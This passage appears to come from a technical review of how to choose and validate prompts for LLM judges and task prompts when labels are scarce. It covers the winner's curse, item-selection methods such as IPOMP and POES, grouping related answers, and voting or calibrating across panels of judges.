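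A team tuning a judge usually has a different problem, because it can test every prompt on the same labels at no extra labeling cost. With 60 labels and cheap model calls, the team should score every candidate on all 60. In the same model, with a spread of 2.5 points, going from 20 to 100 candidates raises the winner's true lead from 3.4 to 4.6 points and the overstatement in its score from 2.9 to 3.9. Testing more prompts can therefore improve the choice while making the winner's score less trustworthy. This applies only if the extra prompts are as good and as varied as the first 20, and if nobody tuned them to the 60 labels.

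Methods that save model calls may be a poor fit for judges. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) analyses *successive halving*, which scores all candidates on a few examples, drops the worst half and repeats the process with more examples for the rest. With 16 prompts and 60 answers, this would need 256 calls instead of 960, but it would drop half the prompts after scoring each on only four answers. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) applied similar budgeted selection to task prompts. A larger budget improved the chance of finding a good prompt, but the benefit tapered off.

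Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, choose the number of items based on how noisy the scores are. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, first scores the starting task prompt on 16 items. It then uses between 10 and 30 items for the rest of the search, aiming for a standard error of ten points. With 250 calls and two rewrites per round, going from 10 items to 25 reduces the number of rounds from 11 to four. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% on test items across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.5% for the next-best optimizer. This approach is useful when calls are expensive, but a team that already has 60 labels would gain nothing by using only half of them.

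*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) describes a method more relevant to small validation sets. The program builds a pool of 100 task prompts using only feedback items, then freezes the pool. It scores 20 of the prompts on the full validation set and returns the best. Validation scores can't influence the wording, so the winner comes from a fixed list and bootstrap bias correction can apply. Choosing the 20 at random did about as well as using a model to predict which would score highest.

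Adding more candidates also stops helping once several prompts get every validation item right, because their scores then give no basis for choosing among them. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) reports that task prompts for IFBench scored at least 44 points lower on the test than on a small validation set where scores had reached the ceiling. The winner's curse probably doesn't explain such a large gap alone, especially if the test used new kinds of instruction, as it did in the GEPA experiments.

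### Choosing which items to score

A random set of 60 answers might contain four failures or fifteen. Stratified sampling reduces this variation by taking a fixed number of answers from each topic or type of customer. Two methods for task prompts select items that should be especially informative.

IPOMP, from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, chooses 20 items in two stages.

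1. Group the labelled items by meaning, sample from every group, and add pairs that are as different as possible.
2. During the search, find items on which the candidates' results are almost perfectly correlated, and replace some of them with dissimilar items.

Compared with the best alternative way of choosing items, IPOMP raised accuracy by 1.6% to 3.1% and cut the variation between runs by at least half.

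*Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces POES, a method for choosing evaluation items that borrows from adaptive exams, which pick questions near a student's level. POES estimates an ability for each prompt and a difficulty for each item, then favours items likely to separate the two best prompts. It also keeps the set varied and swaps only a few items per round. Across 36 tasks, its average accuracy was 6.2 points above the next-best method's, and 20 items chosen by POES worked as well as 30 to 50 chosen by simpler methods.

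Both methods pick from a larger pool of labelled items (about 200 in the POES experiments), so they save model calls but not human labels. Scores on items chosen for being informative also don't estimate accuracy on ordinary answers. Neither study tested judge prompts.

Some ways of grouping items could make the comparison worse. *CRAFT* (2026) divides the validation items for task prompts into eight clusters and uses one per round, because a random subset might be unusually easy. But clusters can also differ in difficulty, so taking a few items from every cluster in each round would guard against an easy subset more directly.

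*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) addresses the cost of human labels with a study design that collects judge ratings for every item and allocates more of the human ratings to items where the judge's ratings are harder to predict. The design is for estimating quality, not for choosing a prompt, and the analysis has to account for the uneven sampling.

### Keeping related answers together

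Answers from the same conversation, customer or template often succeed or fail together. If one is in the validation set and a near-copy is in the held-out set, a rule fitted to the first can also get the second right. The shop should therefore put each whole group in a single set.

The damage from duplicates between the tuning and held-out sets depends on how many there are. Hu and Tang found that 12 TREC questions in their held-out set also appeared word for word among the items available for tuning. Of 144 TREC runs, 58 had used at least one of them, but no run had more than two such questions among the 600 held-out items. Removing all 12 hardly changed the results. A chatbot's logs could contain many more near-copies, and a search for identical text would miss most of them.

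Grouping also affects the paired test. Suppose the shop's nine corrected errors came from three conversations and its four new errors from four others. The rewrite would be 8.3 points ahead when counting answers, but better in only three conversations and worse in four. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges this way, by counting the groups on which each one is ahead. Sixty answers from 20 conversations carry about as much information as 30 unrelated answers if the judge's errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5.

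### Voting instead of choosing

The shop could also keep several prompts and take a majority vote. If it fixes the list in advance, the vote's score has no winner's curse because no winner was selected. Three prompts that are each right 80% of the time would give a vote that is right almost 90% of the time if their errors were independent. If they gave identical results on 80% of answers and independent ones on the rest, the vote would be right only about 82% of the time and would cost three times as much as a single prompt.

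That is a reason to expect combining different models to help more than combining different prompts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since combining models helped on all three benchmarks and combining prompts helped on only one.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) also combined models, in panels of 38 to 174 judges that included reward models, which are trained to score answers. Li used half of the labels in each of four benchmarks to weight the judges and turn their verdicts into probabilities. The full panel gave better probabilities than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. Weak judges helped because their disagreements marked difficult items, and because the method could correct a judge whose errors were consistent.

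The differences were small in absolute terms. On JudgeBench, the average log loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five, which means they typically gave the right answer a probability of 98.4% and 98.1%, respectively. Before calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy, so a team that needs only a pass or fail verdict may still do better with a few good judges.

Combining judges also requires labels. Zhu and colleagues compared simple combinations, such as a weighted average, with a table that learns a separate answer for every pattern of verdicts. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 patterns, so 60 labels would leave most of the table empty. Across four data sets and several label budgets, the simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of them. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer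 depended on six judges at once, but only when there were enough labels to fill it. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing few options when validation labels are scarce, because choosing how to combine judges can overfit, as choosing a prompt can.

The table shows where each safeguard has been tried.

| Safeguard | Evidence from | Main result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Judge prompts, to compare strategies; task prompts, to accept rewrites | Needs hundreds of labels for small gains |
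| One-standard-error rule | Theory; suggested for judge panels | Ignores the number of candidates |
| Select-then-confirm | Task prompts | No better than keeping the higher scorer |
| Shrinkage | Task prompts | Better single decisions, but not better searches |
| PACE | Task prompts | Few useless changes, but misses small gains |
| Validating a frozen pool | Task prompts | Keeps validation scores out of the wording |
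| IPOMP and POES | Task prompts | Save model calls, not labels |
| Labelling only disagreements | Theory | Measures the difference, not the accuracy |
| Splitting by source | One audit of task-prompt data | Little effect there, with few duplicates |
| Voting across prompts | Judge prompts | Worse on two of three benchmarks |
| Combining models | Judges | Better probabilities, but needs labels for calibration |
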